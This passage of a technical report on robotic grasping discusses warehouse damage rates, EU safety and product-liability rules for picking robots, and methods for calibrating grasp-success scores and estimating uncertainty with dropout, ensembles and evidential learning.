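These figures cover the whole task, and most of the damage did not come from the grip itself. Falls to the floor caused more than a quarter of the damage, and pushing books into the shelf caused 14%. Crushing lightweight boxes in the jaws caused 10%, or about 24 boxes in 100,000 attempts. Each item arrived on a conveyor, which made choosing a grasp easier than it is in a crowded bin, so the damage rate for bin picking could be quite different.

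The crushed boxes are an example of the force problem described earlier. The jaws always closed with 80 newtons, which is enough to hold 4.9 kilograms at a friction coefficient of 0.3. A 100-gram box needs only about 1.6 newtons, so the robot squeezed it roughly fifty times harder than necessary. *Stow* suggests adjusting the force to the item's weight, which a warehouse often has on record.

Two of the cases it describes would have happened even with a perfect grasp detector, because a badly chosen grasp pose did not cause them. In one, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the shelf as the robot pushed it out, bent downwards and slid to the floor. The toy was so soft that the robot's sensors could hardly detect the contact. In the other, the pages of a book hit the object next to it and folded back.

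Only about one fall in sixty led to recorded damage, probably because most of the items were packaged. A bare mug would break far more often. The height of the fall matters too. A mug that slips from 80 centimetres lands at about 4 metres per second, with sixteen times the energy of one that slips from 5 centimetres, so a grip that fails as soon as the robot lifts the mug does much less harm than one that fails while the robot is carrying it at height.

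Suction grippers tend to cause a different kind of damage because they pull on the packaging. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 235,000 picks of over 190,000 different objects in an Amazon warehouse, where an arm with a vacuum gripper moved items one at a time from a container to a tray. Staff labelled packaging defects as "open" if the package came open and as "deconstruction" if the object came apart into several pieces. Of the 4,070 videos that show a packaging defect, 2,951 show an opened package and 2,165 show a deconstruction, so about a quarter must show both.

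The researchers chose how many defective and normal picks to include, so these counts don't give a damage rate. They do show that a robot can damage an item without dropping it. A test that records only whether the item reached the tray will count a success even if the gripper tore the carton open. The same test would miss the damage when a firm grip bruises fruit and the bruise appears only later.

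### Neighbouring objects, the robot and the building

A robot can also damage things it was not trying to pick up. In the *Stow* trial, the plank that moved stored items aside caused 6% of the damage, or about 15 items. Some of the items counted as fallen were already on the shelf. In the Amazon data, the corresponding error is a "multi-pick", in which the gripper lifts two or more objects at once. Mitash and colleagues trace some of these to segmentation, the step in which software marks the boundaries between objects. The robot may lift two objects if the software merges them into one, and it may choose a bad grip and drop or damage an object that the software splits in two.

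Segmentation gets worse as the bin fills up. The baseline network's precision score fell from 0.95 out of 1 on images with one to five objects to 0.38 on images with more than 26. A crowded bin therefore makes the robot more likely to misjudge where an object ends, and puts more objects within reach of the gripper.

Damage to the gripper, the arm or a table depends mostly on how fast the arm is moving and how soon it stops. Suppose an arm comes down at half a metre per second, its controller reads a force sensor 500 times a second (the *Stow* robot's control rate), and the arm can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It travels up to 1 millimetre before the controller detects the contact and another 25 millimetres while it brakes. If the arm approaches at 5 centimetres per second, it travels at most 0.35 millimetres in total.

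A rigid table cannot give way by 25 millimetres, so at the higher speed something has to bend or break. The height error that Farhad and colleagues warned about with flat tools creates this danger. The *Stow* robot has force sensors on the tools that touch the shelf, and some of its movements end once the force reaches a set limit. These sensors protect hard surfaces well, but a thin glass might tip over before the force gets that high.

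### Costs that follow from the grasp

The broken object may be the smallest part of the loss. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which describes a warehouse picking system, distinguishes four kinds of failed pick:

- If the item stays undamaged in its container, the robot can try again at little cost.
- If the item falls to the ground, a person may have to remove it, and it may get in the way of other robots nearby.
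- If the gripper lifts several items, the error carries over into later steps of the automated system.
- If the item breaks, somebody has to remove and replace it.

Dropped items can be expensive even if none break. If a worker needed one minute to recover each item, the *Stow* robot would take up nearly ten minutes of someone's time every hour. A leaking bottle adds to the cost because it can ruin everything beneath it in the bin and stop the line for cleanup.

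The planning formula for the *Stow* robot leaves out most of these differences. It compares actions by the number of items the robot can expect to store per hour, so a broken item counts as one failed attempt, the same as an item the robot kept safely in its jaws. When the robot pushed items into free space, attempts that ended in a fault took 10.2 seconds on average, while attempts in which it kept the item took 18.2 seconds. A rule for refusing grasps therefore needs a separate penalty for each outcome, because dropping an item looks better than keeping it when only time is counted.

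Damage is also hard to count automatically. Mitash and colleagues trained a network to detect packaging defects in single images, and it found 73% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of normal picks. If it performed equally well on the damage in *Stow*, it would find 178 of the 244 damaged items in 100,000 picks and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 29 would be real. Mitash and colleagues estimate that warehouses typically need a detector that finds more than 95% of defects and flags fewer than 1% of normal picks. Even then, only about one alarm in five would be real at this damage rate. A company that relies on such a detector may not know its damage rate precisely.

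### What safety standards call harm

Standards differ on whether a broken bottle is a safety matter. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which tells committees how to write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, according to IADC's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), from the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives nearly the same definition from the 1999 edition. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, also includes property.

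ISO 12100, the basic standard for designing safe machines, is narrower, covering injury and damage to health. The 2010 edition does not deal with damage to domestic animals, property or the environment, according to the summary published with ISO's draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (2025). ISO dated the second draft October 2025.

The two positions are compatible. A note reproduced in BSI's *Safety aspects*, the British edition of Guide 51, allows the guide to apply to people only, to people and property, or to people, property and the environment. Each committee can therefore decide whether its standard covers property.

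In a risk assessment of a picking arm under ISO 12100, a crushed hand counts as harm but a crushed carton does not. A broken bottle matters to the assessment only if it could hurt someone, such as a worker who has to reach among the pieces. A designer who wants to know how often the arm will break stock needs a separate assessment, which could use the same steps with a wider definition of harm.

### European rules for machines and AI

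The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets requirements for machines sold in the EU to protect people's health and safety and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property. Some of its more specific provisions mention only people. It defines a safety component as a separately sold part, which can be software, that performs a safety function and whose failure endangers people. When the European Commission decides which types of machine need stricter checks, it considers how badly a person could be hurt and how many people could be affected. A gripper that breaks glass without hurting anyone would rate low on both criteria.

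The EU AI Act, by contrast, includes property in its definition of a safety component. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some AI safety components of regulated products. A component qualifies as a safety component if it performs a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of "persons or property", or if its failure endangers that health and safety. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, kept property in this definition.

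A grasp detector that can smash a bottle might qualify under that definition alone. But the Omnibus also added an exemption for AI used solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation that are unrelated to safety. The exemption does not apply if a failure would endanger "health and safety", and here the text does not mention property. The most natural reading is that a detector used only to automate picking is exempt if it can break objects but not hurt people, although "health and safety" could be short for the longer phrase in the definition.

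A module that estimates uncertainty in order to refuse risky grasps would seem to perform a safety function if its provider sells it as a way to prevent breakage, because its intended purpose is then to protect property. The exemption probably applies if the provider sells the same software as a way to pick more items per hour. An explanatory passage in the European Union's Omnibus supports this distinction, because it leaves the provider to determine the intended purpose.

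Even as a safety component, the module is high-risk only if the product it belongs to requires a safety assessment by an outside body. An assessment required solely because of risks other than health and safety does not count. Property damage alone is therefore unlikely to bring a gripper under the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus also delayed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Duties for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, start on 2 December 2027. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

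EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risk, expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. It adds that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027.

### A broken vase and broken stock

These rules govern how a product must be designed before it is sold. Liability law determines who pays for a broken object, and the main new text is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

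Suppose a household robot sold in January 2027 grips a resident's vase too hard and breaks it. The manufacturer is liable if the robot was defective. The directive counts software as a product, so if a grasp detector supplied by another company was the cause, that company can also be liable. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such a detector into its robot is still liable if the robot is defective.

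A claim is possible only for certain losses. The injured party has to be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, and there is no compensation for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for the defective product itself. Assuming a defect caused the damage, the directive would apply as follows:

| What the robot damages | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's vase | Yes | Private property of a natural person |
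| The resident's floor, stained by water from the vase | Yes | It is also private property |
| The robot's own gripper | No | It is part of the defective product |
| The resident's robot arm, damaged by a defective gripper from another company, fitted without the arm maker's consent | Yes | The gripper is the defective product, and the arm is other property |
| A vase that a self-employed florist uses only in the shop | No | Exclusively professional use |
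| Vases that a company stocks in its warehouse | No | The owner is a company and the use is professional |
| A family's vase in a storage company's warehouse | Yes | The vase is still the family's private property |

The resident still has to prove that the robot was defective, that the vase broke and that the defect caused the breakage. A robot is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so a broken vase alone does not prove a defect. A court would consider the instructions, the foreseeable uses and the robot's ability to learn after sale. A robot that breaks one vase in ten thousand lifts might meet this standard, but one that breaks one in fifty probably would not.

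The European Union's liability directive makes proof easier for the resident. If the resident has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. It also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

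The robot's records could be important evidence. If they show that the network gave the grasp a low success score, the resident could argue that the robot proceeded despite a warning. If the score was high, the resident could argue that it was unreliable, but would need to show more than a single failure. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must also consider whether it failed in that purpose. This would apply to a refusal module sold as protection against breakage.

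The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can usually also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if software under its control, such as a faulty update, caused the defect. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the resident. If the resident was partly at fault, for example by telling the robot to lift the vase despite a clear warning in the instructions, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. The resident has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and an overall limit of ten years also applies.

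If the same gripper breaks vases in a company's warehouse, the company has no claim under the directive. It can still rely on its contract with the robot's supplier, on national liability law or on insurance. A careful buyer would therefore include a maximum damage rate and a method for counting damage in the contract.

Safety rules may also differ between warehouses and homes. A warehouse arm is machinery, so the Machinery Regulation applies to it. The regulation excludes many household appliances that fall under separate EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a home robot might be one of them. Even in the warehouse, the regulation protects property only as far as is "appropriate". Commercial pressure to prevent damage is stronger there than legal pressure, since *Stow* reports that a system like its own is viable only if damage stays very rare.

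## Can the network's own success score serve as a warning?

A grasp detector gives every grasp it proposes a success score, so a robot could treat a low score as a warning without any extra computation. This works only if low-scored grasps fail more often than high-scored ones. To weigh the risk of breaking a bottle against the value of picking up a mug, the robot also needs scores that match real success rates.

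### How a network learns the score

The training data consist of grasps labelled 1 if the object held and 0 if it did not. For each grasp, the network computes a raw number z from the image and the grasp pose, then converts it into a score p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty known as cross-entropy, where y is the label:

$$L=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

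A grasp with a score of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11 if it holds and 2.30 if it fails. If seven in ten of the grasps that the network can't distinguish from one another hold, the average penalty is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.76 at 0.9, so it is lowest when the score equals the true rate. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score would be a calibrated probability of whatever the labels record.

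Labels from real robots are slow to collect. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes a grasp-success predictor that learned from robots' own attempts. *Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports that collecting the data took more than two months with up to 14 robots and produced over 800,000 examples.

### What the labels in Dex-Net 2.0 leave out

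Mahler and colleagues avoided this by computing their labels. Their dataset pairs 6.7 million simulated depth images with grasps on 1,500 3D models. For each grasp, software repeatedly varied the object's pose, the gripper's pose and the friction, and averaged the resulting epsilon metric. It labelled the grasp 1 if this average exceeded 0.002 and the gripper did not collide with anything. About 21% of the examples received this label.

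The score therefore already allows for small position errors, but only for the noise included in the model. The friction coefficients followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so values below 0.2, such as that of a greasy mug, almost never occurred. Every object weighed 1 kilogram and had its centre of mass at the centre of its bounding box, so the labels could not account for objects that are heavy at one end, such as a hammer.

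Averaging before applying the cut-off also hides how often a grasp fails. If epsilon is 0.004 in 60% of the disturbed cases and zero in the rest, the average is 0.0024 and the grasp passes. It receives the same label as a grasp whose epsilon is always 0.0024, although it would fail in 40% of cases.

In tests on a real arm, Mahler and colleagues reported the success rate for grasps with scores above 0.5 separately. Their figures also imply how the other grasps did:

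| Test objects | Held, score above 0.5 | Held, score of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 10 new household objects | 29 of 29 | 11 of 21 |
| 40 new household objects | 68 of 69 | 26 of 31 |
| 8 known 3D-printed objects | about 32 of 34 | about 42 of 46 |

On new objects, the score was a useful warning. A robot that refused every grasp with a score of 0.5 or less would have avoided 15 of the 16 failures in the first two rows, but it would also have refused 37 grasps that held. On the known objects, which had deliberately difficult shapes, the score hardly separated good grasps from bad ones. Even the perfect result in the first row comes from only 29 grasps, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

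A cut-off of 0.5 can mean very different things for different models. A network trained on 400 real attempts scored every grasp above 0.5, yet only 68% of its grasps on new objects held. On known objects, a random forest, which is a simpler kind of model, scored only 5% of its grasps above 0.5, yet 75% of its grasps held.

In many of the failures, the depth image was missing thin parts of an object, so the space they occupied looked free and the network gave high scores to grasps that would hit those parts.

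### Why scores are often too high

*Planning Multi-Fingered Grasps as Probabilistic Inference in a Learned Deep Network* (2018) gives an example of overconfidence on a real robot. Its network predicted success probabilities of at least 96% for two-finger grasps, but only 84% of those grasps held.

Training can make a network overconfident. Once the network classifies almost all of its training grasps correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by making its scores more extreme. Raising the score of a successful grasp from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can do this for grasps it has memorised without getting any better at predicting new ones.

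Choosing the grasp with the highest score also favors grasps whose scores are too high. Suppose a detector proposes 100 grasps that each have a true success probability of 0.8, and its scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will average about 0.93, or about 0.96 with 1,000 candidates, but the chosen grasp will still have a success probability of 0.8. The two-finger system searched for the grasp with the highest predicted success, so this effect may explain part of its error.

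### Measuring and correcting the error

A reliability diagram plots the share of grasps that held in each bin of a calibration test against the bin's average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. *Grasp-HGN* (2025) used this method on a network that chooses between types of grasp and found the network overconfident in every bin.

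The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in the case of grasping is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|h_m-\bar p_m\bigr|$$

where M is the number of bins, n_m is the number of grasps in bin m, N is the total number of grasps, h_m is the share that held and p̄_m is the average score. Fifteen bins of equal width are a common choice, but three are enough for an example with 200 grasps. To keep the arithmetic simple, all grasps in a bin have the same score.

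| Score | Grasps | Held | Share held | Gap | Corrected score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.96 | 100 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 0.115. This average can hide a large error in a single bin, so reporting the largest gap, 0.15 here, also helps.

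The corrected scores come from temperature scaling, which divides the raw number z by a constant T before converting it into a score. A score of 0.96 has a z of 3.18. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.59, which converts to a corrected score of 0.83. The calibration error falls to about 0.01. In practice, engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of grasps with known outcomes.

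Temperature scaling changes the scores but not the order of the grasps, so the robot still chooses the same one. It also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged for any temperature T, so it cannot correct the network if grasps scored 0.5 succeed 75% of the time.

### Calibration of actual grasp networks

*ActiveGrasp* (Lei, Jiang and Daniilidis, 2025) measured calibration in simulated scenes with ten household objects, using 400 trials per system. Four existing grasp detectors had calibration errors between 0.30 and 0.40, meaning their scores differed from the observed success rates by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. Part of this difference may be because not every detector's score is meant as a probability.

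The researchers then improved one of these detectors in steps. They measured its error both on a labelled dataset and on grasps that it generated and a simulated robot carried out:

| Version | Error on the dataset | Error on its own grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| With the surrounding scene as input | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| With a penalty for ranking bad grasps above good ones | 0.14 | 0.17 |
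| With failed grasps as additional training examples | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| With a temperature learned during training | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The original detector's error was twice as large on its own grasps as on the dataset. This is probably partly because choosing the best-scored grasp favors overestimates, and partly because the two tests used different objects. A calibration test therefore needs to use grasps that the robot would attempt. Learning from failed grasps reduced the error most on the dataset and roughly halved it on the detector's own grasps.

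When both detectors used the same method of choosing camera views, the calibrated one grasped 79% of its targets and the uncalibrated one 73%. Lei and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to calibration, but the same training also made the detector much better at ranking grasps. Calibration alone, such as temperature scaling after training, would not have changed which grasp ranked first. Their lowest calibration error, 0.02, comes from about 360 attempted grasps, so chance alone could produce an error of one or two percentage points. All of these calibration figures come from simulation.

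Varying the training images and adding noise to them can also improve calibration. For *Improved GQ-CNN* (2018), Jaśkowski, Świątkowski and colleagues trained a network on the Dex-Net 2.0 data with and without random flips, changes in depth and added noise. These changes turned a very poorly calibrated network into a well-calibrated one, while the share of test grasps it classified correctly fell from 96.7% to 95.8%. The calibration test used simulated images of objects that also appeared in training, so it does not show how well calibrated the scores would be on new objects.

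### Does a second output for uncertainty help?

Son, Kim and Oh, in *Risk-Aware Grasping in Cluttered Environments via Modeling Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add a second output to the success predictor. Their model, PSP-U, takes 13 measurements from the image, such as how much the depth varies, how uneven the surface is and how much of the object is hidden. One output, ŷ, predicts success. The other, s, is the logarithm of a variance σ², which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The training penalty is

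$$L=\tfrac12 e^{-s}\,|y-\hat y|+\tfrac12 s$$

It works like Kendall and Gal's penalty but uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, which limits the influence of outliers. Son and colleagues trained and tested the model on 11,210 real grasp attempts from a logistics centre, keeping 20% for testing. PSP-U was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.8% for a similar network with one output and 75.0% for PointNet++, a network that works directly on point clouds. With about 2,240 test grasps, the 1.3-point lead over the single-output network could be due to chance.

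The model correctly predicted the outcome of 84.1% of the grasps, including failures that it predicted as failures. Discarding the most uncertain half raises this share to over 94%, while in the discarded half it is about 74%. The model was therefore right more often when σ was low. The abstract calls this share the success rate, but the result does not show that 94% of the remaining grasps held.

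Mathematically, the second output seems to add little to an ordinary success probability. If grasps that look alike hold 80% of the time, predicting ŷ = 1 gives the lowest expected absolute error, 0.2. The penalty is then lowest when σ² equals that error, and the two outputs together contain the same information as a single score of 0.8. The largest possible σ under ideal training is about 0.71, for grasps that hold half the time. The failures that PSP-U flagged had values from 0.68 to 0.71, so the model had in effect rated them as about equally likely to hold or fail.

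Sorting grasps by σ should thus give nearly the same order as sorting them by how far an ordinary score is from 0.5. Son and colleagues did not test this with their single-output network, so their results do not show how much the second output helps. A filter based only on σ would also keep grasps that are almost certain to fail, because σ is low for those too. The robot would need to check ŷ as well to avoid them.

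### Success scores in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has used a learned score on a far larger scale, in a fleet of robots that pick packages from piles with suction cups. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes the model that produces the score. It was trained on about 395,000 picks, and its inputs include the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of active suction cups.

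In a fleet test with about 1.16 million picks per method, robots succeeded on 92.28% of picks when they ranked packages by hand-written rules and 93.73% when they ranked them by the learned score, which cut failures by about 19%. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet had handled over 2 billion packages by September 2023.

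A score that helps a robot choose better picks can still be a weak warning of failure. On picks near the centre of a package, the best model's AUROC was 0.758, so a successful pick scored higher than a failed one about three times in four. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that refuses 10% of good picks would catch only about 40% of failures. At that test's 94.4% success rate, the robot would refuse about 94 good picks and avoid about 22 failures in every thousand picks.

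Some failures had causes missing from the model's inputs, such as worn suction cups. The model also could not account for uneven weight inside a package.

The raw scores are also likely to be too low, because the researchers included extra failures in the training data. There were 5.6 successes per failure in training but about 17 in the test. Without a correction, the predicted odds of success are about a third of what they should be, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real success rate of about 75%. Multiplying the odds by three would fix this without changing the ranking.

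*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* reports an AUROC of 0.906 on recorded picks for a newer Amazon model for loose items. Under the same assumption about the distributions, the model would catch about 70% of failures while refusing 10% of good picks. Its AUROC fell to 0.859 on a separate set of picks in which more items were partly hidden, and additional training on such picks raised it to 0.881. The score is therefore less reliable in crowded bins, where the risk to neighbouring objects is greater.

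In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), Li, Keipour and colleagues used a success score to improve picks. They shifted and rotated recorded picks at random, checked which changes raised the score, and trained a second model to predict helpful adjustments. In test workcells with one million picks per method, missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. This is strong evidence that higher scores corresponded to fewer real failures, at least for small changes to picks that were already reasonable.

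However, the share of picks that lifted more than one package rose from 0.84% to 0.89%. The score came from a model trained to predict only missed picks, and the researchers suspect that a stronger hold also makes it easier to lift a neighbouring package. Damage could increase in a similar way, since a robot that optimises a score for holding the mug may choose a grip that holds it well but knocks over the bottle.

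### Ranking grasps by measured quantities

In *Improving Humanoid Grasp Success Rate based on Uncertainty-aware Metrics and Sensitivity Optimization* (2022), Baek, Pohl and colleagues rank grasps without a neural network for predicting success. For each candidate, their software measures four quantities and estimates the uncertainty of each:

- the height of the grasp above the floor
- its distance from the centre of the object
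- the number of other objects that the target supports
- how freely the robot's hand can move at that position

To learn how these quantities relate to success, the researchers had the humanoid robot ARMAR-6 attempt 932 randomly chosen grasps on pipes and boxes in a container, and 32.6% succeeded. They compared each quantity's distribution among successful grasps with its distribution among failed ones, and gave more weight to quantities whose two distributions differed more. A candidate grasp scored well if its values were more typical of successes than of failures. When the robot chose grasps by this score, 138 of 187 succeeded, or 73.8%.

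Height largely determined the ranking, with a weight of 0.460, compared with 0.034, 0.014 and 0.010 for the other three factors. A robot that chose the highest reachable grasp might have done almost as well, but the experiment compared the method only with random choice. The experiment also doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimates helped. Baek and colleagues studied their effect only in simulation, where reducing the assumed uncertainty of the height to a quarter lowered the expected success rate from 73.8% to 57.6%. This suggests that the method is sensitive to those estimates, but tests on a real robot would have to confirm this.

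### Grasps that hold but move the object

A grasp can succeed by every measure so far and still cause damage later. If the fingers close off-centre, the mug may slide or turn before it settles in the grip. The robot then carries it with the handle sticking out where the robot had planned for free space, and may hit a shelf or set the mug down too close to the edge.

*Towards Precise Robotic Grasping by Probabilistic Post-grasp Displacement Estimation* (2019) describes two networks trained on simulated depth images of more than 1,000 industrial parts. One predicts whether a grasp will hold, and the other predicts a probability distribution over how far the part will move and turn. The robot can then choose a grasp that is likely to hold the part and leave it in the expected position. A wide distribution would be a reason to measure the part's position again after lifting it, even if the success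 score is high.

In real tests on new objects, the predicted movement was off by an average of 6.8 millimetres and 3.42 degrees. That may be accurate enough to place a carton on a pallet, but not to carry a mug past a bottle with 5 millimetres to spare. These averages also don't measure whether the predicted distributions are calibrated, for example whether 90% of parts end up within the range that should contain 90% of them.

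## What does disagreement between repeated predictions reveal?

A success score comes from one run of one network, so a score of 0.5 does not show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. To tell the two apart, a robot can collect several predictions for the same grasp and measure how much they differ, which gives an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

### Dropout, ensembles and evidence

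Monte Carlo dropout produces many predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's internal units at every step, which keeps the network from depending too much on any one of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, often 50, and use the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty estimate.

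Repeated predictions with dropout vary more when the score depends on a few large contributions that oppose each other. Suppose the last layer adds up twenty contributions of 0.1 each, which gives a raw number z of 2 and a score of 0.88. If each unit has a 0.2 chance of being off, and the remaining ones are scaled up to compensate, z has a standard deviation of only 0.22. Two contributions of 5 and −3 also add up to 2, but the standard deviation is then 2.9, and in about one run in six the score drops to 0.02. Experiments would have to test whether unfamiliar objects tend to produce predictions of this second kind.

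The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. With the same weights, a rate of 0.5 would double both standard deviations. The raw spread therefore means little until someone compares it with actual errors, and Mansour and colleagues call it only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, usually about five, each trained from different random starting weights. The training labels push the networks towards the same answer on objects like those in the training data, but not on unfamiliar objects, where their answers can differ.

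Evidential learning needs only one run. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions, so it states both a success probability and how much support that probability has. Shi, Mücke and colleagues (2026), in *MS-MEM*, apply this to the question of whether a gripper can grasp an object at a given point. Their network outputs two amounts of evidence, one for and one against. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α and β of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over values between 0 and 1, and from these follow

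$$\text{expected probability}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With 49 units of evidence on each side, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.02. With no evidence, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 1.

The three methods differ greatly in cost. One recent grasp detector, described below, takes 236 milliseconds per image on laptop hardware. If a robot had to do all runs of such a network one after another, the times would be as follows:

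| Method | Networks to train | Runs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 samples | 1 | 50 | 11.8 s |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 1.2 s |
| Evidential learning | 1 | 1 | about 0.24 s |

The warehouse robot in *Stow* stored an item about every 16 seconds, so 11.8 seconds of computing would take up most of that time. A powerful graphics processor can save time by doing many runs at once, and so can using fewer samples. But fewer samples make the estimated spread less accurate. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the estimate is typically off by about 10% with 50 samples and 35% with five.

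The main argument for evidential learning is that it takes little computation. *vMF-Contact* (Shi, Welte and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in earlier work, dropout had trouble representing epistemic uncertainty faithfully, while ensembles improved both accuracy and the reliability of the uncertainty estimate.

None of these methods can detect an error that all the predictions share. If the glass bottle is missing from the point cloud, all five networks in an ensemble might give a score of 0.95 to a grasp that would hit it. Agreement shows that the training data was enough to make the predictions consistent, but they can still be wrong.

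### The same average, two different situations

For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a success probability of 0.5 and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+D,\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here M is the number of networks, p_m is the success probability from network m, and p̄ is their average. The sum gives the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is the aleatoric part. The remainder D, known as mutual information, measures disagreement and is the epistemic part. Two ensembles of five networks might rate a grasp on the mug like this:

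| Predicted probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.5, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.31 bit | 0.69 bit |

In the top row, the networks all predict about a 0.5 chance that the grasp will succeed. The robot should treat this as a real success rate, which may be good enough for a carton just above a padded surface. For a mug beside a glass bottle, the robot should look for a better grasp or move the camera, since the current image doesn't contain enough information to tell whether this grasp will succeed.

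The 0.5 in the bottom row is the midpoint between contradictory predictions. Most of the networks predict either near-certain success or near-certain failure, and the training data did not determine which is right. The robot should leave the mug alone if a failure would be expensive. It should also save the image so that someone can label it or test the grasp where a drop would do no harm.

If we treat the five networks as equally likely accounts of how this mug behaves, then in the bottom row one successful grasp raises the chance that the same grasp holds on an identical mug from 50% to 87%, and one failure lowers it to 13%. In the top row, the chance stays at 50% either way. The difference matters most to a warehouse with a thousand of these mugs, which can expect to drop about half of them under the top row but will probably drop either very few or nearly all of them under the bottom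 row.

For a single attempt, though, both rows imply the same expected loss if the average is correct, so a rule that weighs only the average success probability against the cost of breakage would treat them identically. Disagreement gives a reason to distrust the average and helps in deciding what information to collect. It cannot replace the average, because five networks that all predict a 0.02 probability of success show no disagreement about a grasp that will almost certainly fail.

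The evidential output in *MS-MEM* cannot fully represent the bottom row. Because α and β are never below 1, the widest distribution it can express is uniform over success probabilities from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 0.28 bit of disagreement. The output can therefore represent a lack of knowledge, but not a split between near-certain success and near-certain failure.

### A dropout experiment on grasp maps

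Stephan and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty on the image-based detector GRConvNet, trained on their filtered labels. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they added dropout at a rate of 0.2 before every convolution layer except the first and last, and drew 50 samples per image. For aleatoric uncertainty, they considered adding an output to the detector, but this reduced its average precision by about 2%. They instead left the trained detector unchanged and trained a separate network of the same design to predict the noise. The two networks can run in parallel, so the second adds no time if the hardware allows it.

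They first checked whether epistemic uncertainty is high on input unlike the training data, as it should be. Their best detector was trained only on the areas around labelled grasps, so empty table was in effect missing from its training data. Its epistemic uncertainty was high on the empty table around an object. A version trained on the whole image, including the table, did not have high uncertainty there.

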